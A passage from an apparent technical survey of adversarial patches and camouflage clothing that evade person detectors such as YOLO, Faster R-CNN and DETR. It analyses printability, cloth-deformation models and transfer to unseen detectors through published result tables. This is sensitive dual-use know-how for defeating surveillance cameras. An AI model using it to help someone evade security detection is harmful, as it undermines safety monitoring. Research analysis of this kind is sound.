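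Newer methods allow only printable colours from the start. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) keeps the whole optimisation within a printer's colour range. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) fixes a small palette and moves only the points that determine where each region of colour lies, which produces a pattern that looks like military camouflage. When pasted as a square onto people in COCO photographs, the best of these patterns lowered AP by only 6 points more than an unoptimised pattern in the same colours. When the pattern replaced all the clothing of computer-generated people, AP fell from 70 to 26 with the best palette. The pattern covered more of the body in that test, but the images were also different.

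### Random views and moving cloth

A patch optimised for one exact view may fail when the wearer turns slightly. To address this, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises the average loss over possible views. That average cannot be computed exactly, so the method estimates its gradient from new random transformations at each step. Changes that help at one angle but hurt at most others tend to cancel out over many steps.

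This robustness makes a patch less effective, because one pattern has to work under more conditions. Guesmi and colleagues optimised patches with an image generator, as Hu and colleagues had done, first without transformations and then with noise, rotation and creases. Adding the transformations weakened the patches, raising YOLOv3-tiny's AP from 13.21 to 21.53 when the generator had more freedom, and from 23.43 to 29.82 when they kept it closer to natural images.

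Rotation and scaling treat the patch as a flat board, but a shirt bends. Xu and colleagues filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a chessboard and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin-plate spline, a smooth formula that moves each corner to its new position and fills in the movement between corners. The horizontal movement of a point $(x, y)$ is

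$$\Delta(x,y) = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + \sum_i c_i\, r_i^2 \log r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the point to corner $i$. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical movement. The terms with $a$ shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and those with $c$ bend it.

In digital tests, Xu and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 74% on YOLOv2 with the spline and 48% without it. On Faster R-CNN, the rates were 61% and 34%. The test videos showed the same scenes as the training videos, and the high confidence threshold of 0.7 made misses easier.

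Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their patch with thin-plate splines did worse than their other patches, even in digital tests, and they attribute this to the added difficulty of the optimisation. The two studies may disagree because Xu and colleagues used the splines to copy the movement of a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues used them to simulate random crumpling.

Guesmi and colleagues used a simpler model of creases. It picks a random point on the patch and a direction, draws a line through the point in that direction, and slides the pixels along it. A pixel at distance $d$ from the line moves by the full amount multiplied by

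$$1 - \frac{d^2}{\text{width}^2 + \text{height}^2}$$

On a patch of 30 × 40 pixels, a pixel 10 pixels from the line moves 96% as far as one on it. Each simulated crease is therefore more like a broad slide of the fabric than a sharp fold.

When Guesmi and colleagues deformed the patches in their test images, AP on YOLOv3-tiny rose from 6.54 to 15.44 for their own patch and from 10.02 to 69.20 for the one by Hu and colleagues. The comparison favours their patch because they had optimised it for the same kind of creases. More recent work simulates the scene in three dimensions. The sequence-level clothing study models how a garment moves on a body, and *AdvTiles* (2026) renders its camouflage from many viewpoints and against many backgrounds.

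### Why fine detail disappears

A patch has fewer pixels in the detector's input when its wearer stands further away or when software shrinks the image. When software shrinks an image, each new pixel is a mixture of several old ones. If we shrink the two 4 × 4 patches to 2 × 2 by averaging each block of four pixels, the chessboard becomes plain grey, while the half-black, half-white patch keeps its pattern. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) describes this shrinking as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports an extreme example from aerial photography, in which shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size completely cancelled the attack.

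Bagley and colleagues tried to keep fine detail out of the patch. In every round of the optimisation loop, before the random transformations, they ran an algorithm called SLIC, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour into small regions called superpixels. Every pixel in a region then takes the region's average colour.

This makes step 5 difficult, because a pixel's switch from one region to another is sudden and has no gradient. Bagley and colleagues hold the regions fixed while they calculate the gradient, so each pixel receives the average gradient of its region. If the gradients for the four pixels of a region are 0.4, 0, −0.2 and 0.2, each pixel receives 0.1. SLIC redraws the regions in the next round, so their edges can still move as the colours change.

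### White-box scores on YOLOv2

Bagley and colleagues optimised and tested their patches on YOLOv2, using the INRIA photographs of pedestrians. The detector's own boxes again served as the correct answers, so AP is 100 before a patch is applied.

| Patch | AP | Points below the random patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Random | 92.23 | – |
| Thys-style | 24.97 | 67.26 |
| Thys-style without the printability term | 44.60 | 47.63 |
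| Superpixels added only after optimisation | 30.64 | 61.59 |
| Superpixel patch 1 | 22.23 | 70.00 |
| Superpixel patch 2 | 16.28 | 75.95 |

The ordinary loop accounts for most of the effect, and the superpixels add between 3 and 9 points. Bagley and colleagues tried many superpixel settings, which gives their patches an advantage over a single patch made with the older method. The result for the printability term is surprising, because removing a restriction should allow a stronger attack. There was only one patch of each kind, so the difference could have another cause.

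White-box scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack on the same detector. On YOLOv2 and the INRIA photographs, Thys and colleagues' attack lowered AP to 24.97 in Bagley and colleagues' test, 5.66 in Yan and colleagues' and 2.13 in Hu and colleagues'. A random patch lowered AP to 75.03 in Hu and colleagues' test but only to 92.23 in Bagley and colleagues', so Hu and colleagues' patches probably covered more of each person. Relative to the random patch, the attack lowered AP by 72.90 points in Hu and colleagues' test and 67.26 in Bagley and colleagues', which reduces the difference between the two papers from 23 points to 6. Yan and colleagues list no control patch in their comparison, so their figure can't be adjusted this way.

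### What ties the patch to one detector

Every gradient used to optimise the patch comes from the known detector, so the finished patch depends on that detector's candidate boxes. Wu and colleagues' loss adds up the scores of these boxes, and the patch only has to suppress them. Another detector may place boxes of other shapes on the same person, whose scores the optimisation has not lowered.

Input size also matters. Hu and colleagues resized images to 416 × 416 pixels, while Wu and colleagues used 640 × 640 for their YOLO models. A person 200 pixels tall at the smaller size is about 308 pixels tall at the larger one, and the details of the patch scale with them. The detector's usual input size is not always the best one for optimisation. Wu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN more successfully when they optimised the patches on much smaller images than they used for testing.

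Detectors also differ in what their scores mean. Wu and colleagues attack a score that measures the presence of any object in a two-stage detector, but of a person in a one-stage detector. Xu and colleagues instead pushed every Faster R-CNN box towards the class "background". Recent YOLO models have no objectness score, so the Voronoi study lowered YOLOv10's highest class score at two output layers, one of which normally runs only during training. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), which alters whole images rather than adding a patch, also attacks the predictions that DETR makes at intermediate layers, which have no equivalent in a YOLO model.

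Finally, the patch exploits visual features that the known detector has learned. Wu and colleagues tested this by holding their YOLOv2 patch upside down. It performed poorly, even though its colours, shapes and coverage of the body were the same. In the Voronoi study, changing a finished pattern's colours but not its shapes removed most of its effect. Neither result shows that the features are unique to one detector. Detectors trained on similar photographs of upright people may rely on some of the same features, and a patch that exploits those could work on several detectors.

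## Digital tests on detectors the patch was not trained on

To find out how widely a patch works, researchers digitally paste it onto people in photographs and run the same photographs through several detectors. They don't need to print the patch, so one group can test dozens of detectors under identical conditions.

The results are usually presented as a grid. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes an eight-by-eight grid for patches made by Thys and colleagues' method, which was the baseline for its own attack. The table below gives the AP scores for four of the eight detectors on the INRIA photographs. Each row is the detector used to optimise the patch, and each column is a detector the patch was tested on. The diagonal holds the white-box results, and the other cells hold the transfer results. Each detector's own boxes served as the correct answers, so AP is 100 without a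 patch.

| Patch optimised on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **5.66** | 40.26 | 43.38 | 39.27 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.85 | **13.89** | 70.47 | 51.46 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.90 | 54.93 | **13.39** | 47.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 24.53 | 23.37 | 30.46 | **8.62** |
| Plain grey patch | 67.75 | 76.22 | 81.86 | 61.75 |

The grid has a row for each patch and a column for each detector it was tested on. It is not symmetric, since the Faster R-CNN patch lowers YOLOv3 to 23.37 but the YOLOv3 patch lowers Faster R-CNN only to 51.46.

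Many papers also report an average over the unseen detectors. This average leaves out the detector the patch was optimised on, so it covers a slightly different set in each row. The result for a patch optimised on a hard-to-fool detector is therefore averaged over an easier set.

### Three YOLOv2 patches on seven other detectors

Bagley and colleagues optimised all their patches on YOLOv2 and produced three sets of results, each from tests on five sizes of YOLOv5 (n is the smallest and x the largest), Faster R-CNN and DETR. AP without a patch is again 100 for every detector.

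| Tested on | Random patch | Thys-style patch | Superpixel patch 1 | Superpixel patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 22.23 | 16.28 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 27.47 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 37.73 | 44.20 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 62.36 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 67.70 | 69.14 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 78.26 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 68.86 | 71.11 |
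| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 48.89 | 50.61 |
| Average of the seven unseen | 89.9 | 60.2 | 55.9 | 59.0 |

Superpixel patch 2 lowers AP the most on YOLOv2, the known detector, to 16.28, but AP on the unseen detectors still averages 59.0. Compared with the random patch, it lowers AP by 76 points on YOLOv2 and by an average of 31 points on the unseen detectors, a transfer gap of 45 points.

On YOLOv2, the detector known to the attacker, superpixel patch 1 came second, six points behind patch 2. But it beats patch 2 on six of the seven unseen detectors and loses on the seventh, YOLOv5x, by less than half a point. On YOLOv5s, the older Thys-style patch beats both. An attacker who chose the patch with the best white-box score would have chosen one that transfers slightly worse. The two superpixel patches differ only in the number of superpixels, 4,000 and 3,600, but with only one patch of each, these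 results do not show that 4,000 is the better setting.

Huang and colleagues' full grid has a more extreme case in the YOLOv3-tiny patch, which was the most effective on its own detector, with an AP of 1.39, and the least effective on unseen ones, with an average of 61.83. The YOLOv4 patch was the least effective on its own detector (19.67) but had the second-best average on unseen ones (36.17). These results are harder to interpret than Bagley and colleagues' because some detectors are easier to attack than others.

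The average for superpixel patch 2 also covers a wide range of results. AP with this patch rises with each increase in model size, from 33.91 on YOLOv5n to 77.83 on YOLOv5x. The reduction in AP relative to the random patch shrinks from 58 points to 11. An attacker who learned that a camera runs YOLOv5 would still need to know the model size to predict how well the patch would work.

### How much of the drop is just covering the body?

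Bagley and colleagues describe transfer to DETR as moderate and put Faster R-CNN among the detectors their patches affected least, but most of this apparent difference comes from DETR being worse at finding people who are partly covered. With superpixel patch 2, DETR scores 50.61 and Faster R-CNN 71.11. A random patch alone lowers DETR's score by 22 points and Faster R-CNN's by only 5. The optimised patch lowers them by a further 27 and 23 points, respectively.

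The same calculation works for Wu and colleagues' grid, the first systematic one of this kind. The grid includes two YOLO models and two versions of Faster R-CNN. R50-C4 looks for regions in image features at a single resolution, while R50-FPN uses several resolutions. The table splits each drop into the part that a grey patch also causes ("covering") and the rest ("pattern").

| Patch optimised on | Tested on | No patch | Grey | Optimised patch | Covering | Pattern |
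|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | R50-FPN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| YOLOv2 | R50-C4 | 78.7 | 45.9 | 21.1 | 32.8 | 24.8 |
| YOLOv3 | R50-FPN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 18.5 |
| R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 22.6 | 15.6 | 25.4 |
| R50-C4 | YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 37.9 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| R50-C4 | YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 16.0 | 8.0 |

The patch trained on YOLOv2 lowers R50-FPN's score from 82.2 to 21.5, but a plain grey patch causes more than half of that drop, so the full drop overstates how well the trained patch transfers. The patch trained on R50-C4 lowers YOLOv3's score by 24 points, and a grey patch lowers it by 16.

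Wu and colleagues concluded that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN but that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. Part of this asymmetry comes from the patch covering the person, because a plain grey patch lowers the Faster R-CNN models' scores by about twice as many points as the YOLO models' scores. A YOLOv2 patch lowers R50-FPN's score by 60.7 points and an R50-FPN patch lowers YOLOv2's by 41.0, but the patterns account for 28.5 and 25.4 of those points. Between YOLOv2 and R50-C4, the effect of the pattern alone is still asymmetric, at 24.8 points against 10.1.

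How much of a patch's effect is attributed to its pattern, rather than to covering the person, depends on the control. Replacing the grey patch with Wu and colleagues' random patch raises the pattern's share of the R50-C4 patch's effect on YOLOv3 from 8.0 points to 12.4. Grey may also not be neutral. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) covered people with several shades of grey and found that all 28 of their detectors were sensitive to the middle shade. They suspect a side effect of training, because developers often use that shade to pad images or fill the gaps between joined images. If so, a mid-grey control overstates the effect of covering and understates transfer.

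### Larger and smaller models

Bayer and colleagues made the largest of these grids. They optimised ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors from six families: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. They then tested every patch on every detector. Each cell combines ten patches, so one unusually strong or weak patch affects the result less than in Bagley and colleagues' test. All the patches had the same position and relative size on the body. Bayer and colleagues measured how far mean AP fell from the score without a patch, and put the controls in separate columns.

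Within a family, patches from a larger model usually transferred better than patches from a smaller one. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best. Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. The ranking was similar on COCO and on the INRIA photographs used for optimisation, although covering people with noise reduced detection far more on COCO.

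Huang and colleagues' baseline patches transferred better when trained on the full version of a detector than on its tiny version. Average AP on unseen detectors, where lower means a stronger attack, was 36.17 with the YOLOv4 patch and 55.90 with the YOLOv4-tiny patch. It was 57.19 with the YOLOv3 patch and 61.83 with the YOLOv3-tiny patch. But deeper networks did not always produce better patches across detector families. YOLOv2 has a much shallower network than YOLOv3, yet average AP with its patch was 36.46. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch also did better than their YOLOv3 patch on both versions of Faster R-CNN.

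Bayer and colleagues found that patches from almost every other family lowered YOLO-NAS's score more than patches optimised on YOLO-NAS itself, and much the same was true of RT-DETR. Patches optimised on these two models may therefore do badly on other detectors because they are weak to begin with, rather than because they transfer poorly. The optimisation may have worked less well on these models, in which case a better method could let an attacker use them as stand-ins for unseen detectors.

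Larger models also seem harder to fool with a patch optimised on another detector. Bayer and colleagues saw this for YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, and Bagley and colleagues' YOLOv5 results show the same trend. The camouflage in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, optimised on the mid-sized YOLOv10b, lowered the AP of the small YOLOv9s by 50 points but that of the large YOLOv9e by only 18, relative to unoptimised patterns in the same colours. Some small models, however, lost far less than larger ones. The smallest models in a family scored about 20 points lower than the largest even with an unoptimised pattern, so their AP had less room to fall, and a small drop may not mean they are robust.

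### Is Faster R-CNN a good model to optimise on?

Wu and colleagues found that patches optimised on Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO. In Huang and colleagues' baseline tests of eight detectors, however, the Faster R-CNN patch transferred best, with an average AP of 26.75 on the other seven. It had the lowest AP of any transferred patch on five of those seven and came within about a point of the lowest on the other two, so the choice of detectors in the average does not explain its lead.

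The raw scores of the two studies, like the white-box scores on YOLOv2, are not directly comparable. In Huang and colleagues' tests, T-SEA patches lowered AP to 5.76 or less on the detectors they were trained on, while *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 20.21 for T-SEA on the same set of photographs. For a fairer comparison, the table shows how many points lower AP was with each patch than with that study's grey control, using R50-FPN for Wu and colleagues.

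| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Wu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 26.5 | 53.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | 25.4 | 43.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 25.4 | 52.9 |
| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | 18.5 | 10.3 |

In the first row, where each patch is tested on the detector it was trained on, Huang and colleagues' Faster R-CNN patch was twice as strong as Wu and colleagues' R50-FPN patch, a difference of almost 27 points. The R50-FPN patch lost almost none of its effect when tested on YOLO, but that effect was only 26.5 points to begin with. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch even beat the R50-FPN patch on R50-FPN (21.5 against 23.5, where lower is stronger) and the R50-C4 patch on R50-C4 (21.1 against 24.5), which suggests that the optimisation on Faster R-CNN left a lot of room for improvement.

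Several differences in design could be responsible. Wu and colleagues lowered the objectness scores of Faster R-CNN's first stage, while Huang and colleagues describe their target only as "object confidence". Wu and colleagues optimised their Faster R-CNN patches on images with a shortest side of 250 pixels and tested them at 800, whereas Huang and colleagues used 416 × 416 images throughout. The studies also used different photographs, and Wu and colleagues took COCO's labels as the correct answers, while Huang and colleagues took the detectors' own boxes. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

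The best model to optimise on can also change with the attack method. Faster R-CNN did better than YOLOv2 with the baseline attack, but when Huang and colleagues used their full T-SEA attack, YOLOv2 did better, with an average of 9.16 on unseen detectors against 10.91 for Faster R-CNN (lower is better).

If Yan and colleagues' text is right about which axis of their TriPatch grid lists the tested detectors, Faster R-CNN ranks in the middle as a detector to train patches on. Its patch lowered seven YOLO models to an average AP of 14.4 on INRIA, while patches trained on YOLO models lowered the other YOLO models to averages between 9.7 and 16.4. I would give this grid less weight than the other two because it has no control patch and its scores don't match the text. Yan and colleagues write that their attacks generally worked better on INRIA than on COCO, but 55 of the 64 scores are lower on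 COCO, which means the attacks were stronger there.

Together, these grids give no good reason to call Faster R-CNN a poor stand-in. Wu and colleagues' result is better read as a finding about their particular patches.

### Transfer to and from transformers

The evidence on transformer detectors is just as divided. Patches optimised on RT-DETR transferred poorly in Bayer and colleagues' tests, but the Deformable DETR patch in *AdvSerial* had a success rate of about 74% on YOLO models. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports a success rate of 71.73% for a camouflage pattern optimised on Deformable DETR and tested on Faster R-CNN. Both successful patterns covered most of the clothing, while Bayer and colleagues used a square on part of the body. A larger pattern can alter more of the detector's input, but the transformers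 also differed, so coverage may not fully explain the results.

Attacks that alter the whole image transfer differently from patches. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), earlier work found that they transfer readily among variants of DETR but far less well to Faster R-CNN. Because they change every pixel slightly, they may exploit details of one architecture that a printed pattern cannot.

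Closely related detectors outside the transformer family also share weaknesses. The clothing-texture study's highest reported transfer rate, 92.22%, was from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to trace an object's outline.

*AdvSerial* is less clear about transfer in the other direction, from YOLO to a two-stage detector. No YOLO patch in its grid exceeds 30% on Faster R-CNN, but a separate comparison in the paper gives 79.24% for its YOLOv2 patch, and the paper does not explain the difference. In that comparison, seven earlier attacks optimised on YOLOv2 transferred a little, reaching 20% to 30% on Faster R-CNN, compared with about 6% for white, grey and random patches.

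### Newer YOLO models

Much of this research still optimises patches on YOLOv2, partly because that makes comparison with earlier work easy, but a camera installed today is more likely to run a newer detector. *AdvSerial* tested eight YOLOv2 patches on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, using computer-generated people seen from above against roadside backgrounds. The table shows recall, the share of people the detector still found.

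| Patch, all optimised on YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 92.00 | 96.65 | 95.43 |
| T-SEA | 95.43 | 97.62 | 94.67 |
| AdvReal (a 2026 attack) | 82.86 | 85.88 | 92.57 |
| AdvSerial | 63.81 | 67.05 | 92.38 |

The first three patches lost most of their effect on YOLOv2, where their success rates were 46% to 54%. AdvSerial's patch kept some of its effect on YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n but almost none on YOLOv12n. This test had no control patches, so some of the remaining misses may have occurred because the patches covered part of the person.

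Newer detectors can still be fooled, however. The patterns in the Voronoi study lowered the scores of a range of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 models by an average of 37 points, close to the 32 to 43 point drop for YOLOv10b in the main test. Even the small YOLOv12n's score fell by 27 points. Here the known detector was released within a year or two of the others, and the pattern replaced all of a person's clothing. The study advises caution about the result because every pattern came from the same model.

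Yan and colleagues report strong transfer from an old model to newer ones. According to the paper's description of its results grid, the YOLOv2 patch lowered AP to 12.35 on YOLOv8 and 15.67 on YOLOv9. These figures are hard to reconcile with AdvSerial's results for older YOLOv2 patches, but the attacks and the images both differed. Yan and colleagues pasted their patches onto the INRIA photographs, where people are usually large and seen from street level, a view that shows more of a pattern on the chest than a high camera does.

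*AdvTiles* uses the most modern set of detectors, ten in all, including YOLOv13, YOLO26 and two variants of DETR. Its camouflage covers a shirt and trousers on a computer-generated person. The pattern optimised on YOLOv8 had a success rate of 75.8% on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. It transferred to YOLO26 even though that detector has no objectness score and, by default, no non-maximum suppression. Random camouflage reached 12.8% on YOLOv5, so covering the clothes with any pattern explains little of the 75.8%. The paper doesn't report this control for FCOS, where it would be most useful.

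The abstract of *AdvTiles* also claims an average success rate of 86.2% "across multiple detectors". The paper does not specify whether this average covers white-box results, transfer results or both, so it can't be used as evidence of transfer. A white-box average seems most likely, because the white-box rate on YOLOv5 is 97.5% and the transfer rates appear to be lower. The paper gives the three transfer results above as examples of patterns that "perform relatively well", and one of them is only 63.2%, so the average of all the transfer results is unlikely to be as high as 86.2%.

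None of these grids includes an open-vocabulary detector, which detects whatever a user describes in words rather than a fixed list of classes. Such detectors are trained to link images to text, so the results for YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR may not apply to them.

### The same detectors on other photographs

A grid normally uses one set of photographs, and the transfer gap can vary greatly depending on which set is used. Huang and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLOv5 with the INRIA photographs, again using Thys and colleagues' method, and then tested it on COCO images of people and on security camera footage.

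| Photographs | AP on YOLOv5 (known) | Average AP on seven unseen detectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.39 | 48.25 | 34.86 |
| COCO | 45.83 | 52.54 | 6.71 |
| Security cameras | 38.07 | 34.08 | −3.99 |

On COCO, the gap between YOLOv5 and the unseen detectors almost closes because the patch's score on YOLOv5 gets 32 points worse, while its score on the unseen detectors barely changes. The optimisation had fitted the patch to the INRIA photographs as well as to the detector, so much of its advantage on YOLOv5 disappeared with new photographs.

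On the security footage, the patch worked slightly better against the unseen detectors than against the one it was trained on. Huang and colleagues did not report a control patch for this footage, so the average of 34.08 may partly reflect how poorly these detectors detect any covered person in such images.

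## Experiments on what makes a patch transfer

YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN differ in architecture, training, input size and the meaning of their scores. If a patch works on one and fails on the other, a grid of transfer results can't show which difference is responsible, so researchers change one factor at a time. Much of the theory behind these experiments comes from work on image classifiers.

### Gradient alignment

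An attacker changes an image in the direction that most increases the known model's error. The change fools an unseen model only if it also increases that model's error. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express this as a formula. Let $g_k$ and $g_u$ be the gradients of the known and unseen models' errors with respect to the pixels, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. For a small change, the unseen model's error rises by about

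$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_k \cdot g_u}{\lVert g_k\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_u\rVert\cos\theta$$

With white-box access to the unseen model, the attacker could raise its error by $\varepsilon\lVert g_u\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of that increase that transfers.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the known model's gradient is (3, 4). If the unseen model's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96, and a change of size 1 along the known model's gradient raises the unseen model's error by 4.8, compared with 5 for a white-box attack. If the unseen model's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is zero and the same change does not affect its error, although a white-box attack would still raise it by 5.

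Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the known model's error on an image varies between versions trained on different samples of the same data. If the error varies a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run. Something similar may explain why Wu and colleagues' YOLOv3 patch lost more than half its effect on a retrained YOLOv3.

To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained known and unseen classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits. They made a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier, mostly by changing how strongly training penalised complexity. Attacks built on the simpler versions transferred better on average, even when those versions were trained on only a fifth of the data. The cosine also correlated with the share of the white-box effect that survived transfer. Tests on Android malware gave similar results.

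This seems to conflict with the finding by Bayer and colleagues that larger detectors usually produce more transferable patches. However, the neural networks in the digit experiment differed in complexity penalty, not size. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms. Bayer and colleagues did not measure gradients, so we can't tell from their grid whether larger detectors have gradients better aligned with those of other detectors or simply allow a stronger patch.

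The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small changes or for models whose response is nearly linear, but a patch replaces every pixel in a region, often with a very different colour. Gradient alignment could plausibly explain why some patches transfer, but the formula can't predict a patch's AP on an unseen detector.

### Shared training and shared parts

Models trained in similar ways may have similar gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured this for two classifier architectures, ResNet18 and VGG16. Their gradients were most alike when both models were trained on images altered in the same way, especially by blending images together. But training the attacker's model on altered images made its gradients less similar to those of models trained in other ways. An attacker who copies one target's training may therefore do worse against other targets.

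There is also some direct evidence from detectors. Bayer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Staff and colleagues attacked detectors trained on different sets of photographs. The more two detectors' training data overlapped, the better the attack transferred between them.

Attacks can transfer poorly even between detectors that share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) found that attacks built on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone transferred very poorly to two versions of the one-stage detector SSD, which can also use VGG16. Those attacks altered the whole image, so a patch might behave differently.

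The similarities between two models that help an attack transfer may also depend on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a shared backbone mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Pretraining is the general training a network receives before developers adapt it to a task. Many developers start from the same public pretrained networks, which could help an attacker who has never seen the target.

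Studies of person detectors often attribute transfer to architecture without testing its effect separately. *AdvSerial* attributes weak transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN to differences in their output layers and training objectives. Yan and colleagues credit transfer among YOLO models to features of their shared architecture. Both explanations are plausible, but the detectors compared differ in several ways at once.

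In another experiment, Wu and colleagues optimised patches to hide people, horses or buses, then placed each one on people. AP for people was 83.3 without a patch, 35.8 with a grey patch, 5.5 with the person patch and 16.0 with either the horse or the bus patch. Relative to the grey patch, the horse and bus patches lowered AP about two thirds as much as the person patch did. Much of the person patch's effect must therefore come from disrupting features that the detector uses for many kinds of object. If other detectors rely on the same features, the patch could work on them too.

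The patches' appearance gives weaker evidence about what makes them transfer. Bayer and colleagues ran all 280 of their patches through an image classifier and mapped them by the features it extracted. Patches optimised on detectors from the same family tended to cluster. The patches furthest from the centre of the map, which were optimised on RT-DETR and a small YOLOv8, also lowered detectors' scores the least. Patches that transfer well may therefore share visual features, although distances on this kind of map are only a rough guide to similarity.

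### A patch can overfit its detector

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. Huang and colleagues argue that a patch overfits in the same way. An attacker adjusts the patch much as a developer adjusts a model's weights, but fits it to a fixed detector as well as a fixed set of images. The detector is therefore part of the training data, and an attacker with only one detector has a very small sample.

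Their attack, T-SEA, adapts three standard remedies for overfitting:

- **Varied images.** The attacker slightly crops, resizes, rotates and recolours the photographs, so that the patch can't depend on their exact details.
- **Random changes inside the detector.** Many networks contain blocks that add a correction to their input, turning $z$ into $z + F(z)$. T-SEA sometimes multiplies the correction by a random number, so the patch has to work on many slightly different versions of the detector.
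- **Masking.** At random, T-SEA covers part of the patch with a plain square during optimisation. The rest of the patch has to work without the hidden part, which discourages the optimisation from concentrating the effect in one area.

Huang and colleagues tested each remedy separately with YOLOv5 as the known detector.

| Patch optimised on YOLOv5 | AP on YOLOv5 | Average AP on seven unseen detectors |
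|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| Baseline with varied images | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| Baseline with random changes inside the detector | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Baseline with masking | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three remedies | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Varying the images made the patch 5 points worse on YOLOv5 and 6 points better on the unseen detectors. The overfitting analogy predicts this trade-off, because a patch fitted less closely to one detector should generalise better. The other two remedies improved both scores, so they may simply have produced a stronger patch.

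The full attack narrowed the transfer gap, measured against a grey patch, from 43.8 points to 27.1. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because AP on YOLOv5 was already down to 13.39 and can't go below zero, while AP on the unseen detectors had much more room to fall.

The gain also extended beyond the YOLO family. With the full attack, AP fell from 47.71 to 17.14 on Faster R-CNN and from 50.73 to 30.78 on SSD. The gain was smaller with some other known detectors. With YOLOv3, for example, T-SEA lowered SSD's AP by only 7.5 points more than the older attack did.

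### Which baseline is it?

The table's first row has a labelling problem. Huang and colleagues call it their "enhanced baseline", which is Thys and colleagues' attack with a smaller patch during optimisation and a different schedule for reducing the size of each update. But both scores, 13.39 and 48.25, are identical to those Huang and colleagues report for the original attack in their main results.

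These attacks should not give the same scores. With YOLOv2 as the known detector, the original attack left an average AP of 36.46 on unseen detectors, while the enhanced baseline left 16.59. The row in the YOLOv5 table is therefore probably the original attack, mislabelled, though the paper's text leaves this unclear.

If the table's first row is the original attack, the drop from 48.25 to 19.59 combines the three remedies with the changes to the schedule and patch size. On YOLOv2, where the paper reports the steps separately, those two changes account for nearly three quarters of the improvement in transfer, and the remedies then lowered the average only from 16.59 to 9.16. It is also unclear whether the single-remedy rows include the schedule and size changes. If they do, the table has no correct baseline for them, and a remedy that appears to help could have done harm.

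Huang and colleagues also ran the original attack on YOLOv5 with five algorithms for updating the patch's pixels. Average AP on unseen detectors ranged from 32.93 to 55.97. Adam and PGD produced almost equally strong patches on YOLOv5, with AP of 13.39 and 13.58, but their averages on unseen detectors were 48.25 and 38.70. Changing the update algorithm can therefore improve transfer by almost 10 points without improving the white-box score.

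### A bound that needs many detectors

Huang and colleagues support their analogy with a result from learning theory. It limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data:

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

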